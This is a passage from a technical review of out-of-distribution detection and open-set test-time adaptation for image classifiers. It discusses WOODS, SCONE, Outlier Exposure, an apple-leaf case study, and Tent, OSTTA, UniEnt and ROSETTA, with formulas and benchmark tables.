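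### Later tests and remaining disagreements

Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested SCONE with collected outliers but no altered images. On CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC, SCONE's accuracy on noisy images was 78.80%, compared with 87.35% for the original network. This result is relevant to developers who cannot collect altered images before release, but SCONE was not designed for these conditions.

*Temp-SCONE* (Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that SCONE also performs worse when deployment conditions change over time. It adds a penalty when the network's confidence shifts too much from one period to the next. In its experiments, the penalty improved detection and accuracy on corrupted images when the data changed gradually, but made little difference when successive datasets were unrelated.

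*Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization* (2024) and *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) also reuse SCONE's mixture of clean, noisy and OOD images. Much of the evidence on detecting novel inputs while staying accurate on altered images of known classes therefore comes from CIFAR-10 with one kind of noise.

Detectors that don't change the classifier's weights largely avoid this loss of accuracy. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares several methods that adjust a trained network's internal signals to get better scores. On average, these methods kept the original accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, although one variant gained accuracy on some corruptions and lost it on others.

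Researchers also disagree about which altered images a classifier should accept. Li and colleagues argue that in many applications a model should handle noisy images or a new hospital's scans, not just flag them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) counters that some alterations make an image unfit for the task, and that a detector should reject such images. By that standard, a detector may be right to reject a badly damaged photograph of a dog, but accepting the photograph and labelling it "cat" is still a mistake.

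## WOODS: unlabelled deployment data with a limit on lost accuracy

Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning both need images already identified as outliers, but many of the images that a deployed classifier accumulates show known classes. In *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) propose WOODS, which trains on the unsorted mixture. It also sets an explicit limit on how far the classification loss may rise, whereas ordinary joint training only gives that loss a fixed weight.

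### The objective and its two caps

Let $A_{\text{wild}}$ be the share of wild images that the detector accepts as ID, $R_{\text{ID}}$ the share of labelled ID images that it rejects, and $L_{\text{class}}$ the average classification loss on the labelled images. WOODS looks for the network weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; A_{\text{wild}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_{\text{ID}} \le \alpha, \qquad L_{\text{class}} \le \tau.$$

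The detector rejects an image if its energy is above zero. Katz-Samuels and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05, so the detector may reject about one labelled image in twenty. They set $\tau$ to twice the loss of the original network.

The loss cap therefore allows accuracy to fall somewhat. The loss on an image is $-\log$ of the probability of its correct class, so doubling the loss squares that probability. If a network gave the correct class 90% on every image, that probability could drop to 81% without changing any label. If it gave the correct class 60%, the probability could drop to 36%, low enough for another class to overtake it. The cap is applied to training images, so accuracy on new images may fall by more than the training loss suggests.

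### Why a mixture can replace pure outliers

Write $\pi$ for the OOD share of the wild data (the $1-\kappa$ of the earlier formula) and $A_{\text{OOD}}$ for the share of OOD images that the detector accepts. Then

$$A_{\text{wild}} = \pi\,A_{\text{OOD}} + (1-\pi)\,(1-R_{\text{ID}}).$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 wild images are OOD and that the detector rejects 5% of ID images. It then accepts 855 of the 900 ID images. If it also accepts 80 of the OOD images, it accepts 935 images in total, and if it accepts only 10, the total is 865. As long as the rejection rate for ID images stays at 5%, the total can fall only if the detector accepts fewer OOD images, so the total can be used to reduce that number without knowing which images are OOD.

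Without the first cap, the detector could bring the total to zero by rejecting everything. WOODS enforces the cap by using the labelled images to measure how many ID images the detector rejects. A detector that rejects fewer than 5% of them can usually lower the total by becoming stricter, so the best solution rejects the full 5%.

The argument is weaker when outliers are rare. OOD images make up only a fraction $\pi$ of the mixture, so an error in estimating the accepted share of the mixture can produce an error $1/\pi$ times as large in the accepted share of OOD images. If the first is off by one percentage point, the second can be off by 10 points when $\pi$ is 0.1 and by 20 points when it is 0.05. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a bound of this form for two classes. The bound also grows with the flexibility of the network, and it may be too loose to be informative for deep networks,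 which can fit even random labels. They argue that their small learning rate, their penalty on large weights and the classification task itself all limit this flexibility in practice.

The argument also holds only if the ID images in the mixture resemble the labelled ones. If they do not, the detector can reject them without exceeding either limit. This happened when the mixture contained noisy images, and Bai and colleagues developed SCONE to prevent it.

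### How a broken cap raises the penalty

Counts of accepted images have no useful slope for training, so WOODS replaces them with a smooth score,

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,wE(x)}},$$

which is near 1 for an image with very negative energy and near 0 for one with very positive energy. Training also adjusts the steepness $w$. For rejected ID images WOODS uses $1 - a(x)$. The two scores add up to one for every image, so the mixture argument holds for the smooth version too.

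To enforce the caps, WOODS uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which turns a problem with limits into a series of problems without them. Let $u$ be the amount by which a quantity exceeds its cap, negative if it is below. Each cap adds a penalty to the objective,

$$\psi(u) = \begin{cases} \nu u + \dfrac{\beta}{2}u^2 & \text{if } \nu + \beta u \ge 0,\\[2mm] -\dfrac{\nu^2}{2\beta} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

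where $\nu$ is a multiplier and $\beta$ a penalty weight. The slope of this penalty, $\nu + \beta u$, determines how strongly the capped quantity influences training. After each epoch, the method raises $\nu$ in proportion to $u$ if the cap is broken and lowers it if there is room to spare. If the excess is larger than a tolerance of 0.05, it also multiplies $\beta$ by 1.1 or 1.5, depending on the setting.

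Suppose the cap on classification loss is 0.20 and the actual loss stays at 0.40, so $u$ is 0.20. Let $\nu$ start at 0 and $\beta$ at 1, with a step size of 1 for $\nu$ and a factor of 1.5 for $\beta$.

| Epoch | $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Influence of the classification loss, $\nu+\beta u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 2.25 | 0.85 |

If the loss then drops to 0.10, the influence falls to 0.26 and $\nu$ begins to shrink. The penalty weight $\beta$ never shrinks.

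When the classification loss is far enough below its cap, $\nu + \beta u$ is negative and the penalty is constant, so the classification loss has no effect on training. In joint training with a fixed weight, it always has some effect. WOODS therefore lets the network lose accuracy in exchange for better detection more freely than joint training does until the loss approaches the cap, and much less freely beyond it.

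*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, favours this arrangement because changing a penalty weight changes the problem that training solves, while changing a multiplier's step size affects only how well training solves it. A developer can also state a tolerable loss of accuracy more easily than a suitable weight. However, *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) notes that the method is not standard in constrained deep learning.

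### Results on CIFAR-100

Katz-Samuels and colleagues used a WideResNet-40-2 and split the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images in half. One half supplied labelled images for the updates, and the other half, without labels, supplied the ID part of the mixture. In the main experiment, 10% of the mixture was OOD. All the methods in the lower four rows trained on this mixture, so Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning treated every image in it as an outlier. FPR95 is averaged over five OOD sets, and the accuracies of the updated networks are averaged over five runs, with standard errors.

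| Training | ID accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network (MSP) | 75.96% | 79.94% |
| Outlier Exposure | 71.65% ± 0.4 | 18.89% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 73.46% ± 0.8 | 19.72% |
| WOODS | 74.79% ± 0.5 | 11.53% |
| WOODS with a separate detector | 75.22% ± 0.2 | 7.80% |

On CIFAR-100, WOODS lost 1.17 points of accuracy, about a quarter of the loss from Outlier Exposure, and detected outliers better. In slides about the method, Katz-Samuels and colleagues say that it works "without sacrificing performance on ID classification". This is accurate for CIFAR-10, where WOODS matched the original network's accuracy of 94.84% and lowered FPR95 from 50.04% to 3.77%. It somewhat overstates the CIFAR-100 result, though the loss there was small.

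The variant in the last row attaches a small extra network to the classifier's features and uses its output as the detection score. The class outputs are then no longer used for both classification and detection, which might explain the slightly higher accuracy, but the difference of 0.43 points could be due to chance. Katz-Samuels and colleagues expect this variant to do worse on unfamiliar kinds of outlier, since the extra network learns to detect outliers only from the wild data. The energy score, by contrast, detects some outliers even before such training.

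Two experimental conditions favoured detection. First, the OOD images in the mixture came from the same dataset as those in the test, so a network tested on house numbers had already trained on house numbers. When the outliers in the mixture were random web images instead, the average FPR95 on the five test sets was 54.3%. Second, the settings were chosen using held-out images known to be OOD, which a developer with only wild data would not have. The paper describes an alternative that needs no such images. The developer sets each candidate detector's threshold to accept 95% of held-out ID images, then picks the candidate that accepts the smallest share of a held-out mixture, by the same reasoning as in training.

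Differences in the amount of labelled data also complicate the comparison of accuracies. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, a later paper on wild data, states that the baselines with 75.96% accuracy learned from all 50,000 labelled images, while its own method had only 25,000. WOODS started from a network already trained on CIFAR-100, apparently the 75.96% one, but its updates also used only half of the labels. Some of its lost accuracy may therefore come from continued training on fewer images rather than from the outliers. Training the same network further on those 25,000 images without any wild data would settle the question, but none of these comparisons includes that test.

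### What hidden ID images cost

With 10% OOD images in the mixture, a batch of 128 wild images contains about 115 ID images and 13 outliers. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier towards flat predictions on all 128, and in the same step towards confident predictions on 128 labelled images. Nearly half of the ID images in each step are therefore trained towards flat predictions. The correct label could still score highest, but with a smaller lead, as with the dog picture that is equally common among ID images and outliers.

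Katz-Samuels and colleagues varied the mixture on CIFAR-100, with random web images as outliers. Each cell in the table below lists ID accuracy, then FPR95 on held-out web images.

| OOD share of the mixture | Outlier Exposure | Energy fine-tuning | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73.63% / 75.33% | 75.77% / 66.91% | 75.92% / 62.48% |
| 10% | 73.53% / 72.18% | 75.27% / 64.24% | 75.64% / 55.51% |
| 20% | 72.89% / 65.40% | 75.00% / 56.07% | 75.26% / 49.87% |
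| 50% | 73.00% / 53.70% | 74.87% / 48.12% | 75.72% / 45.00% |
| 100% | 74.99% / 44.29% | 74.85% / 43.42% | 75.60% / 45.61% |

With pure outliers, Outlier Exposure was one point less accurate than the original network. With ID images in the mixture, it lost another 1.4 to 2.1 points. The labelled images were the same throughout, so this second loss comes from training the network to make low-confidence predictions on its own classes. The loss was largest when 20% of the mixture was OOD and did not grow steadily with the share of ID images. The outlier weight may have differed between rows, because three values were tried for Outlier Exposure.

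Energy fine-tuning shows no such loss of accuracy in this experiment. Its accuracy was highest when 95% of the mixture was ID, probably because its penalty on ID images hidden in the mixture can raise their energy by lowering all the logits together, which does not change the predicted class. The penalties on labelled and hidden ID images also push the energy in opposite directions, so the network may change less. Its detection did get worse, with an FPR95 of 66.91% at the smallest OOD share.

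WOODS gained its advantage in detection as ID images were added to the mixture. When the mixture contained only outliers, it was not the best detector. This pattern supports the claim that WOODS handles ID images in the mixture better. Its accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of the original in every row.

Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, explain why hidden ID images do so much harm to Outlier Exposure. They measured the outlier loss on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 true outliers, using a network that had not yet trained on outliers. The network was more confident about the ID images, so their loss was generally higher and they would influence the update more than the true outliers. For example, with ten classes and the remaining probability spread evenly, raising the top probability from 91% to 99.91% doubles the loss from 4.15 to about 8.3.

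The smooth score in WOODS flattens out for images with very negative energy. With $w = 1$ and an energy of −10, its slope is about 0.00005, so an ID image in the mixture that the network recognises clearly has almost no effect on training. The outlier loss, by contrast, has a slope of nearly 0.99 on the top logit of a confidently classified CIFAR-100 image. A true outlier that the network very confidently mistakes for a known class also has little effect under WOODS, so this flattening may slow learning about the hardest outliers.

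Fukuda and Aizawa get a similar effect by changing the outlier loss itself. They replace $-\log p_k$ with the first $t$ terms of its Taylor series around $p_k = 1$,

$$-\log p_k \;\approx\; \sum_{n=1}^{t}\frac{(1-p_k)^n}{n}.$$

Their paper prints $n!$ in the denominator, but the series for $-\log p_k$ has $n$. With 30 terms, a class with almost no probability contributes at most about 4.0, whereas $-\log p_k$ has no upper limit. On CIFAR-100 with 5% OOD images in the mixture, FPR95 was 61.29% with this loss, 65.92% with WOODS and 82.28% with ordinary Outlier Exposure. The original network had an FPR95 of 74.67% with the energy score, so updating it with Outlier Exposure on that mixture made detection worse. Fukuda and Aizawa do not report ID accuracy, so their results do not show whether the truncated loss also preserves it.

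### Sorting the mixture before training

Later methods first try to pick the outliers out of the wild data. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) presents one such method, SAL, which computes the gradient that each wild image would produce if its predicted label were correct. It selects the images whose gradients differ strongly from those of the labelled images, then trains a separate yes-or-no output on them alongside the classifier.

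With textures as outliers, SAL's filter wrongly selected 3.7% of the ID images in a CIFAR-100 mixture and missed 30% of the OOD images. At those rates, 1,000 wild images with 100 outliers would yield 70 true outliers and 33 ID images, so about a third of the selected images would be ID. On the 10% mixture, SAL's average FPR95 was 1.88%, but its accuracy was 73.71%, lower than that of either version of WOODS. The paper attributes SAL's loss of accuracy to having half as many labelled images.

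In *Medix*, Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025) also filter by gradients, repeatedly removing the wild images that most distort the median gradient of the mixture. They used mixtures with 50% OOD images from the same sources as the test images.

| Training on CIFAR-100 | ID accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 73.38% | 14.26% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 72.76% | 14.70% |
| WOODS | 73.91% | 6.74% |
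| Medix | 73.33% | 5.42% |

In this comparison, WOODS was two points less accurate than the original network and only about half a point more accurate than Outlier Exposure. Its accuracy advantage was much larger when 90% of the mixture was ID, as expected if the advantage comes from handling hidden ID images. Abbas and colleagues attribute their own loss of accuracy to the same cause, having 25,000 labelled images instead of 50,000. On CIFAR-10, Medix lowered FPR95 to 0.80%, but its accuracy was 93.58%, more than a point below both WOODS and the original network. So far, better sorting has improved detection but has not recovered the lost accuracy.

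### A trial on apple leaves

The CIFAR experiments use tiny photographs and settings that many researchers have refined. Shah's apple-leaf study, posted in May 2026, tested the methods on a practical task. It used 15,675 photographs of leaves in five classes: scab, frog-eye leaf spot, rust, powdery mildew and healthy. The classifier was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 8,527 labelled leaf images. The wild data for WOODS consisted of another 1,505 leaf images, without labels, and the 1,600 ImageNet-O outliers, so about half of it was OOD.

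Shah tested detection on photographs of cars, textures and flowers. Each of the last three columns lists AUROC, then FPR95.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.934 | 0.482 / 100% | 0.775 / 94.2% | 0.415 / 100% |
| Sigmoid outputs | 0.942 | 0.751 / 90.4% | 0.844 / 66.0% | 0.794 / 74.5% |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.936 | 0.873 / 55.1% | 0.933 / 27.6% | 0.826 / 84.7% |
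| Energy fine-tuning | 0.923 | 0.938 / 30.6% | 0.942 / 23.1% | 0.952 / 21.2% |
| WOODS | 0.916 | 0.777 / 85.8% | 0.874 / 59.7% | 0.762 / 84.7% |
| Extra OOD class | 0.944 | 1.000 / 0% | 1.000 / 0% | 0.999 / 0.1% |

WOODS had the lowest accuracy and detected outliers less well than energy fine-tuning on all three sets. This comparison puts WOODS at a greater disadvantage than the CIFAR comparison did, because Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning received only true outliers. It shows what a developer loses by having unsorted data, but not how well the other two methods would have performed on the same mixture.

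The sigmoid baseline needed no outliers. It replaces the softmax with five separate outputs, each estimating the probability of its own class independently. The probabilities no longer have to add up to one, so all five can be low for a flower. This network was 2.6 points more accurate than WOODS and better at detecting flowers, but somewhat worse at detecting cars and textures. Shah suggests it as a stronger default baseline. For a developer whose classifier uses a softmax, it would be worth trying before any training on wild data.

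The classifier in the last row has a sixth output for outliers and was retrained from the ImageNet weights. Shah treats it as an upper bound because it assumes labelled outliers from the start. But it used the same 1,600 outliers as Outlier Exposure and energy fine-tuning, and it had both the best detection and the highest accuracy, so the two goals did not conflict on this dataset. The task may have been unusually easy for this approach, because the leaf photographs all come from one collection and look alike, and a network could learn to recognise their shared style. Li and colleagues found that an "unknown" class generalised poorly to objects unlike its training examples.

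The unmodified baseline's features contained information that its softmax scores did not capture. When Shah scored each image by the distance between its features and those of the five nearest training images, AUROC on flowers was 0.81, higher than with WOODS, without any update to the model. The same analysis gives the softmax score an AUROC of 0.58, but the main results give 0.415, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Energy fine-tuning raised the distance score's AUROC to 0.98, which suggests that it improved the features as well as the energies.

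### The run that collapsed

In an early run of WOODS on the leaf images, validation accuracy fell by 20%, and the energies of ID images rose from about −8 towards 0, the boundary for rejection. Shah traced the failure to the penalty for rejecting too many ID images. The step size for the multiplier was too large, so the multiplier overshot whenever the network exceeded the cap on rejected ID images. Rejections then stayed above the cap, and the penalty weight $\beta$ grew after every epoch until it exceeded 20, which takes eight epochs with a starting value of 1 and a factor of 1.5.

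Shah made three changes, after which training was stable:

- a multiplier step size of 0.001 instead of 0.1
- a cap of 10% on rejected ID images instead of 5%
- an upper limit of 5 on $\beta$, which the original method does not have

The growth of $\beta$ is a plausible but incomplete explanation. Shah says the large $\beta$ made the wild-data loss dominate the objective. But in the formula of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, $\beta$ multiplies the penalty for rejecting ID images, so a larger value should push those images' energies further below zero. Training steps that had become too large for the learning rate could have raised the energies instead, as could a difference between the program and the formula. A very large penalty for exceeding one cap could also outweigh the classification loss, whichever way the energies moved.

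The step size alone probably did not cause the failure either. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tried 0.1, 1 and 2 on CIFAR, and the value that failed on the leaves was the lowest of these, 0.1. On CIFAR the network met the cap on rejected ID images to within the tolerance, which stops $\beta$ from growing. The leaf training set was a third of the size, and its images were heavily blurred and changed in colour during training, which may have kept some ID energies high. Shah does not report the effect of each change separately.

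With the looser cap, a detector that uses the zero-energy boundary may reject 10% of the labelled leaf images during training. FPR95 does not measure this drawback.

Like WOODS, Outlier Exposure failed at first. With a high learning rate and a large outlier weight, it pushed the network towards flat predictions on leaves as well as outliers. Training with outliers from the start, which Hendrycks and colleagues had recommended, did not converge stably on this dataset. Shah found the learning rate to be the most important setting for all three methods that fine-tune on outliers or wild data. If it is too high, the outlier loss dominates training before the classification loss can counteract it.

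### How stable the accuracy was

Shah describes balanced accuracy as "remarkably stable" across the methods, at 0.916 to 0.944, and concludes that training for OOD detection does not have to reduce it. The extra-class result supports that conclusion for this dataset, and so does Outlier Exposure, which kept its accuracy while improving detection on every set. "Remarkably stable" fits energy fine-tuning and WOODS less well, because they lost 1.1 and 1.8 points of accuracy.

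A mistake on a rare class lowers balanced accuracy more than a mistake on a common one, and the test set has 965 leaves with scab but only 237 with powdery mildew. A loss of 1.8 points could mean 87 more mistakes on scab or 21 more on mildew. The sampling error for this test set is about half a point, so the 0.2-point gain from Outlier Exposure means little, while the loss from WOODS is probably real. The study doesn't report the variation between training runs, which could be larger than the sampling error.

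The reported accuracies also come only from the runs that worked. For each method, Shah chose the best configuration from a small search and then the best of three saved versions of the network, one of which was selected for validation accuracy. A developer who follows the same procedure can expect similar protection, but one who applies published CIFAR settings directly might see the 20% collapse. All the experiments ran on a single Apple M2 processor, which ruled out a thorough search. WOODS has more settings than the other methods, so limited tuning probably put it at the greatest disadvantage.

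The mixture of images in the trial may also have suited WOODS better than a real one would. Shah expects more than half of the images that deployed systems collect to be OOD, which would help WOODS. Katz-Samuels and colleagues think a mostly ID mixture is more realistic, and in their experiments WOODS detected outliers less well as the OOD share fell. An app that farmers use mainly to photograph leaves would be closer to the mostly ID case.

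## UniEnt and ROSETTA: adapting to changed conditions while rejecting new classes

On a foggy morning, farmers may open an app that was trained on clear photographs of apple leaves. The app receives foggy photographs of leaves, which it should still label, and of flowers, which it should reject. Neither AUTO nor Tent suits this mixture, because AUTO lowers confidence on the foggy leaves and Tent raises it on everything, including the flowers. UniEnt uses Tent's update to raise confidence on images that seem to belong to known classes, and the opposite update to lower it on the rest. ROSETTA, published in April 2026, replaces the opposite update with one meant to do less harm when an image is sorted into the wrong group.

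### A stream of corrupted images

*Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test that later work builds on. A network trained on CIFAR-10 is tested on CIFAR-10-C, with its 15 corruptions presented one after another at full strength. Half of the 200 images in each batch show house numbers with the same corruption, so noise or blur doesn't reveal which images belong to new classes. The network predicts a class for every image in the unlabeled batch, takes one training step on the batch, and keeps the updated weights for the next one.

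ID accuracy here refers to the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and the detection score is energy.

### How Tent lowers entropy

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, change only the network's normalisation layers. For each channel of the signal, such a layer subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a scale and a shift:

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

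Tent computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch and trains $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the weights, to lower the entropy of the predictions. If a step of size $\eta$ acted directly on the logits, it would change logit $k$ by

$$\Delta f_k(x) = \eta\,p_k(x)\,\big(\log p_k(x) + H(x)\big).$$

For probabilities of (0.57, 0.35, 0.08), the entropy is 0.89, and a step of size 1 that lowers it changes the logits by (+0.19, −0.06, −0.13). This raises the probability of the leading class, whether or not that class is correct. A step that raises entropy has the opposite effect.

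Tent works well when every image belongs to a known class. On CIFAR-10-C, Wang and colleagues used it to cut the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%, although recomputing the batch statistics without any training already cut it to 17.3%. Tent can also reinforce mistakes. A network trained on handwritten digits mislabelled 71.3% of house numbers before Tent's updates and 79.8% after.

New classes make such reinforcement much more common. In the experiments of Lee, Das and colleagues, adding corrupted house numbers to the stream raised Tent's error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 12.56% to 27.80%. Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, attribute this kind of increase to two causes: the house numbers distort the batch statistics, and Tent trains the network to assign them confidently to known classes. The training steps seem to cause most of the increase,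 because the error rate of a network that only recomputed its batch statistics rose only from 14.49% to 15.73%.

### EATA, CoTTA and OSTTA

EATA and CoTTA add protection against forgetting. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes EATA as updating only on images whose predictions have entropy below a set threshold. EATA also skips redundant images and penalises changes to the weights that matter most for what the network has already learned. CoTTA trains the network on the averaged predictions of a teacher network, whose weights are a running average of the network's own. It also randomly restores some weights to their original values.

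OSTTA filters the updates by comparing the current network with the original one. Let $c$ be the class that the original network predicts for an image, and let $p^0$ be the original probabilities. OSTTA lowers the image's entropy only if

$$p_c(x) \ge p^0_c(x).$$

The test works because correctly labelled images of a class tend to push the weights in similar directions, so each one raises confidence on the others. Mislabelled images push in different directions, and their confidence often falls even though Tent's loss favours a rise. After 50 passes through the corruptions, the change in confidence separated correct predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 89.42%, compared with 58.29% for current confidence.

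Gao and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10-C, with corrupted house numbers as the new classes. They used a WideResNet-40-2 whose original training included artificially altered images. One pass covers all 15 corruptions.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy over ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 81.73% | 77.89% | 79.45% | 81.73% |
| New batch statistics only | 84.20% | 80.40% | 76.84% | 84.20% |
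| Tent | 79.38% | 65.39% | 95.94% | 32.61% |
| EATA | 80.92% | 84.32% | 71.66% | 40.94% |
| CoTTA | 85.77% | 85.89% | 72.40% | 35.90% |
| OSTTA | 84.44% | 72.74% | 77.02% | 83.83% |

CoTTA had the best accuracy over one pass, but neither CoTTA nor EATA stayed accurate over ten passes. Their safeguards slow the loss of old knowledge but don't stop the network from learning false labels for house numbers. For example, EATA's entropy threshold doesn't filter out a house number that the network confidently classifies as a truck.

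OSTTA kept its accuracy but detected house numbers less well than a network that only recomputed its batch statistics. Discarding a suspected house number prevents a harmful update, but it doesn't train the network to reject house numbers, and the remaining updates still raise the network's confidence.

### UniEnt: opposite updates for two groups

UniEnt makes use of the images that OSTTA would discard. It first compares each image's features in the original network with the final-layer weights of every class:

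$$s(x) = \max_k \frac{h_0(x)\cdot w_k}{\|h_0(x)\|\,\|w_k\|}.$$

A high value means that the features point in the direction of some known class. UniEnt rescales the values within the batch and fits two bell curves to them. Images that more probably belong to the upper curve form the presumed ID group $B_{\text{ID}}$, and the others form the presumed OOD group $B_{\text{OOD}}$. The loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{|B_{\text{ID}}|}\sum_{x\in B_{\text{ID}}} H(x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda_1}{|B_{\text{OOD}}|}\sum_{x\in B_{\text{OOD}}} H(x) \;-\; \lambda_2\, H(\bar p),$$

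where $\bar p$ is the average prediction over the whole batch. The last term keeps that average spread over the classes, so that the network doesn't lower its entropy by giving every image the same label. A variant, UniEnt+, replaces the hard split with weights. An image with a 70% probability of being ID contributes 0.7 to the first term and 0.3 to the second.

Raising entropy changes confident predictions less than the outlier loss in AUTO and Outlier Exposure does. With ten classes, a top probability of 99% and the rest spread evenly, the gradient on the top logit has a magnitude of 0.07 for entropy and 0.89 for the outlier loss. Raising entropy therefore does less harm when a confidently classified known image is mistaken for an outlier, but it also does less to correct the network when it confidently classifies a house number as a truck.

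### Why accuracy rises with Tent and falls with OSTTA

UniEnt can replace the loss in Tent, EATA or OSTTA without changing the rest of the method. With Tent as the base, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 79.38% to 84.31% and AUROC from 65.39% to 92.28%. With OSTTA as the base, AUROC rose from 72.74% to 96.20%, but accuracy fell from 84.44% to 82.46%.

| Base | Update | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
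|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | Base alone | 79.38% | 65.39% | 95.94% |
| Tent | Lower entropy on presumed ID images only | 85.04% | 81.80% | 68.89% |
| Tent | Also raise entropy on presumed OOD images | 84.31% | 92.28% | 36.74% |
| OSTTA | Base alone | 84.44% | 72.74% | 77.02% |
| OSTTA | Lower entropy on presumed ID images only | 84.86% | 84.96% | 62.66% |
| OSTTA | Also raise entropy on presumed OOD images | 82.46% | 96.20% | 16.37% |

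Tent's main problem was that it trained on house numbers as if they were known objects. UniEnt's filter removed many of those updates and raised accuracy by 5.66 points. OSTTA already had a filter, so adding UniEnt's raised accuracy by only 0.42 points. Raising entropy on presumed OOD images then lowered accuracy with both methods, by 0.73 points with Tent, where the filter's larger gain hides the loss, and by 2.40 points with OSTTA.

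The explanation applies only partly to CIFAR-100-C, where UniEnt lowered OSTTA's accuracy from 60.03% to 58.69%. Introducing the new filter and the entropy loss on presumed ID images accounted for 1.08 points of the drop, and raising entropy accounted for only another 0.26. With 100 classes, UniEnt's filter may choose worse training images than OSTTA's does.

The term that spreads the average prediction can do much more harm. On CIFAR-100-C with OSTTA, raising its weight $\lambda_2$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered accuracy from 58.69% to 43.89% and AUROC from 94.84% to 91.19%. Varying $\lambda_1$ over the same range changed accuracy by only about a point. With Tent, a higher $\lambda_2$ lowered accuracy by less than three points and improved AUROC from 87.02% to 94.53%. A developer who adds UniEnt to another method can't assume the same weight will suit it.

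UniEnt was stable over ten passes on CIFAR-10-C. With Tent as the base, its accuracy was still 84.07%, compared with 32.61% for Tent alone.

### What filter mistakes do

In the ROSETTA paper, *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that raising entropy conflicts with lowering it because no filter sorts corrupted images reliably. They measured the share of images that each of several filters put in the right group. The "best threshold" is the one that gives the most correct decisions, but finding it requires knowing the true groups, so a deployed system couldn't choose it.

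| Filter | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bell curves, as in UniEnt | 74.73% | 70.74% | 55.42% |
| Entropy, best threshold | 75.98% | 70.15% | 67.08% |
| Energy, best threshold | 75.43% | 68.79% | 65.42% |

In a batch of 100 known images and 100 house numbers, separating the two with 76% accuracy means 48 mistakes. If the mistakes are evenly divided, the update pushes 24 known images towards flat predictions and 24 house numbers towards confident ones. The misclassified known images are often blurred or noisy photographs.

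A rough calculation shows how these mistakes limit the choice of the weight $\lambda_1$. Suppose the filter is right for 75% of each group and every image responds equally strongly. The net push towards confidence is then $0.75 - 0.25\lambda_1$ for known images and $0.25 - 0.75\lambda_1$ for house numbers. The update raises confidence on known images and lowers it on house numbers only if $\lambda_1$ is between 0.33 and 3. If the filter is right 55% of the time, as on ImageNet-C, the range shrinks to 0.82–1.22.

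Detection can also improve outside that range, because it depends on the difference in confidence between known and new images. On CIFAR-100-C with Tent, Gao and colleagues used $\lambda_1 = 0.2$. By this calculation, the classifier's confidence on house numbers would still rise at that value, but by less than its confidence on the known images.

The filter also makes mistakes when the stream contains no new classes, because it still divides each batch in two. On CIFAR-10-C without house numbers, Zhao and colleagues measured 85.85% accuracy for Tent and 83.26% with UniEnt added.

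### Why lowering entropy enlarges feature vectors

Zhao and colleagues also describe a side effect that doesn't depend on the filter. Ignoring any constant term, the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(x) = \|w_k\|\,\|h(x)\|\cos\theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the image's features and the weights of the class. The weights $w_k$ stay fixed during the updates. The network can make a prediction more confident either by turning the features towards one class or by making the whole feature vector longer, and the trainable scales in the normalisation layers make lengthening easy.

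If a known image has logits of (2, 1.5, 0), doubling the length of its feature vector changes them to (4, 3, 0). The top probability rises from 0.57 to 0.72 and the negative energy from 2.56 to 4.33, so the image looks more familiar, although the change adds no information about its class. On CIFAR-10-C, Zhao and colleagues found that feature vectors grew steadily during adaptation for both known images and house numbers, but stayed about the same length without adaptation.

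This growth probably isn't the main reason that Tent detects house numbers badly. If every vector grew by the same factor, the ranking of images by their largest logit wouldn't change. Lowering entropy on presumed ID images alone also gave a slightly higher AUROC (81.80%) than recomputing the batch statistics (80.40%). However, because of the growth, an operator with a fixed energy threshold would accept more and more images over time.

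### ROSETTA's two losses

ROSETTA keeps UniEnt's filter, the entropy loss on presumed ID images and the term for the average prediction. It drops the loss that raises entropy and adds an angular loss and a feature-norm loss. The angular loss turns the features of presumed ID images towards their predicted class:

$$L_{\text{ang}} = \frac{1}{|B_{\text{ID}}|}\sum_{x\in B_{\text{ID}}}\left(1 - \frac{\mu_c\cdot h(x)}{\|\mu_c\|\,\|h(x)\|}\right).$$

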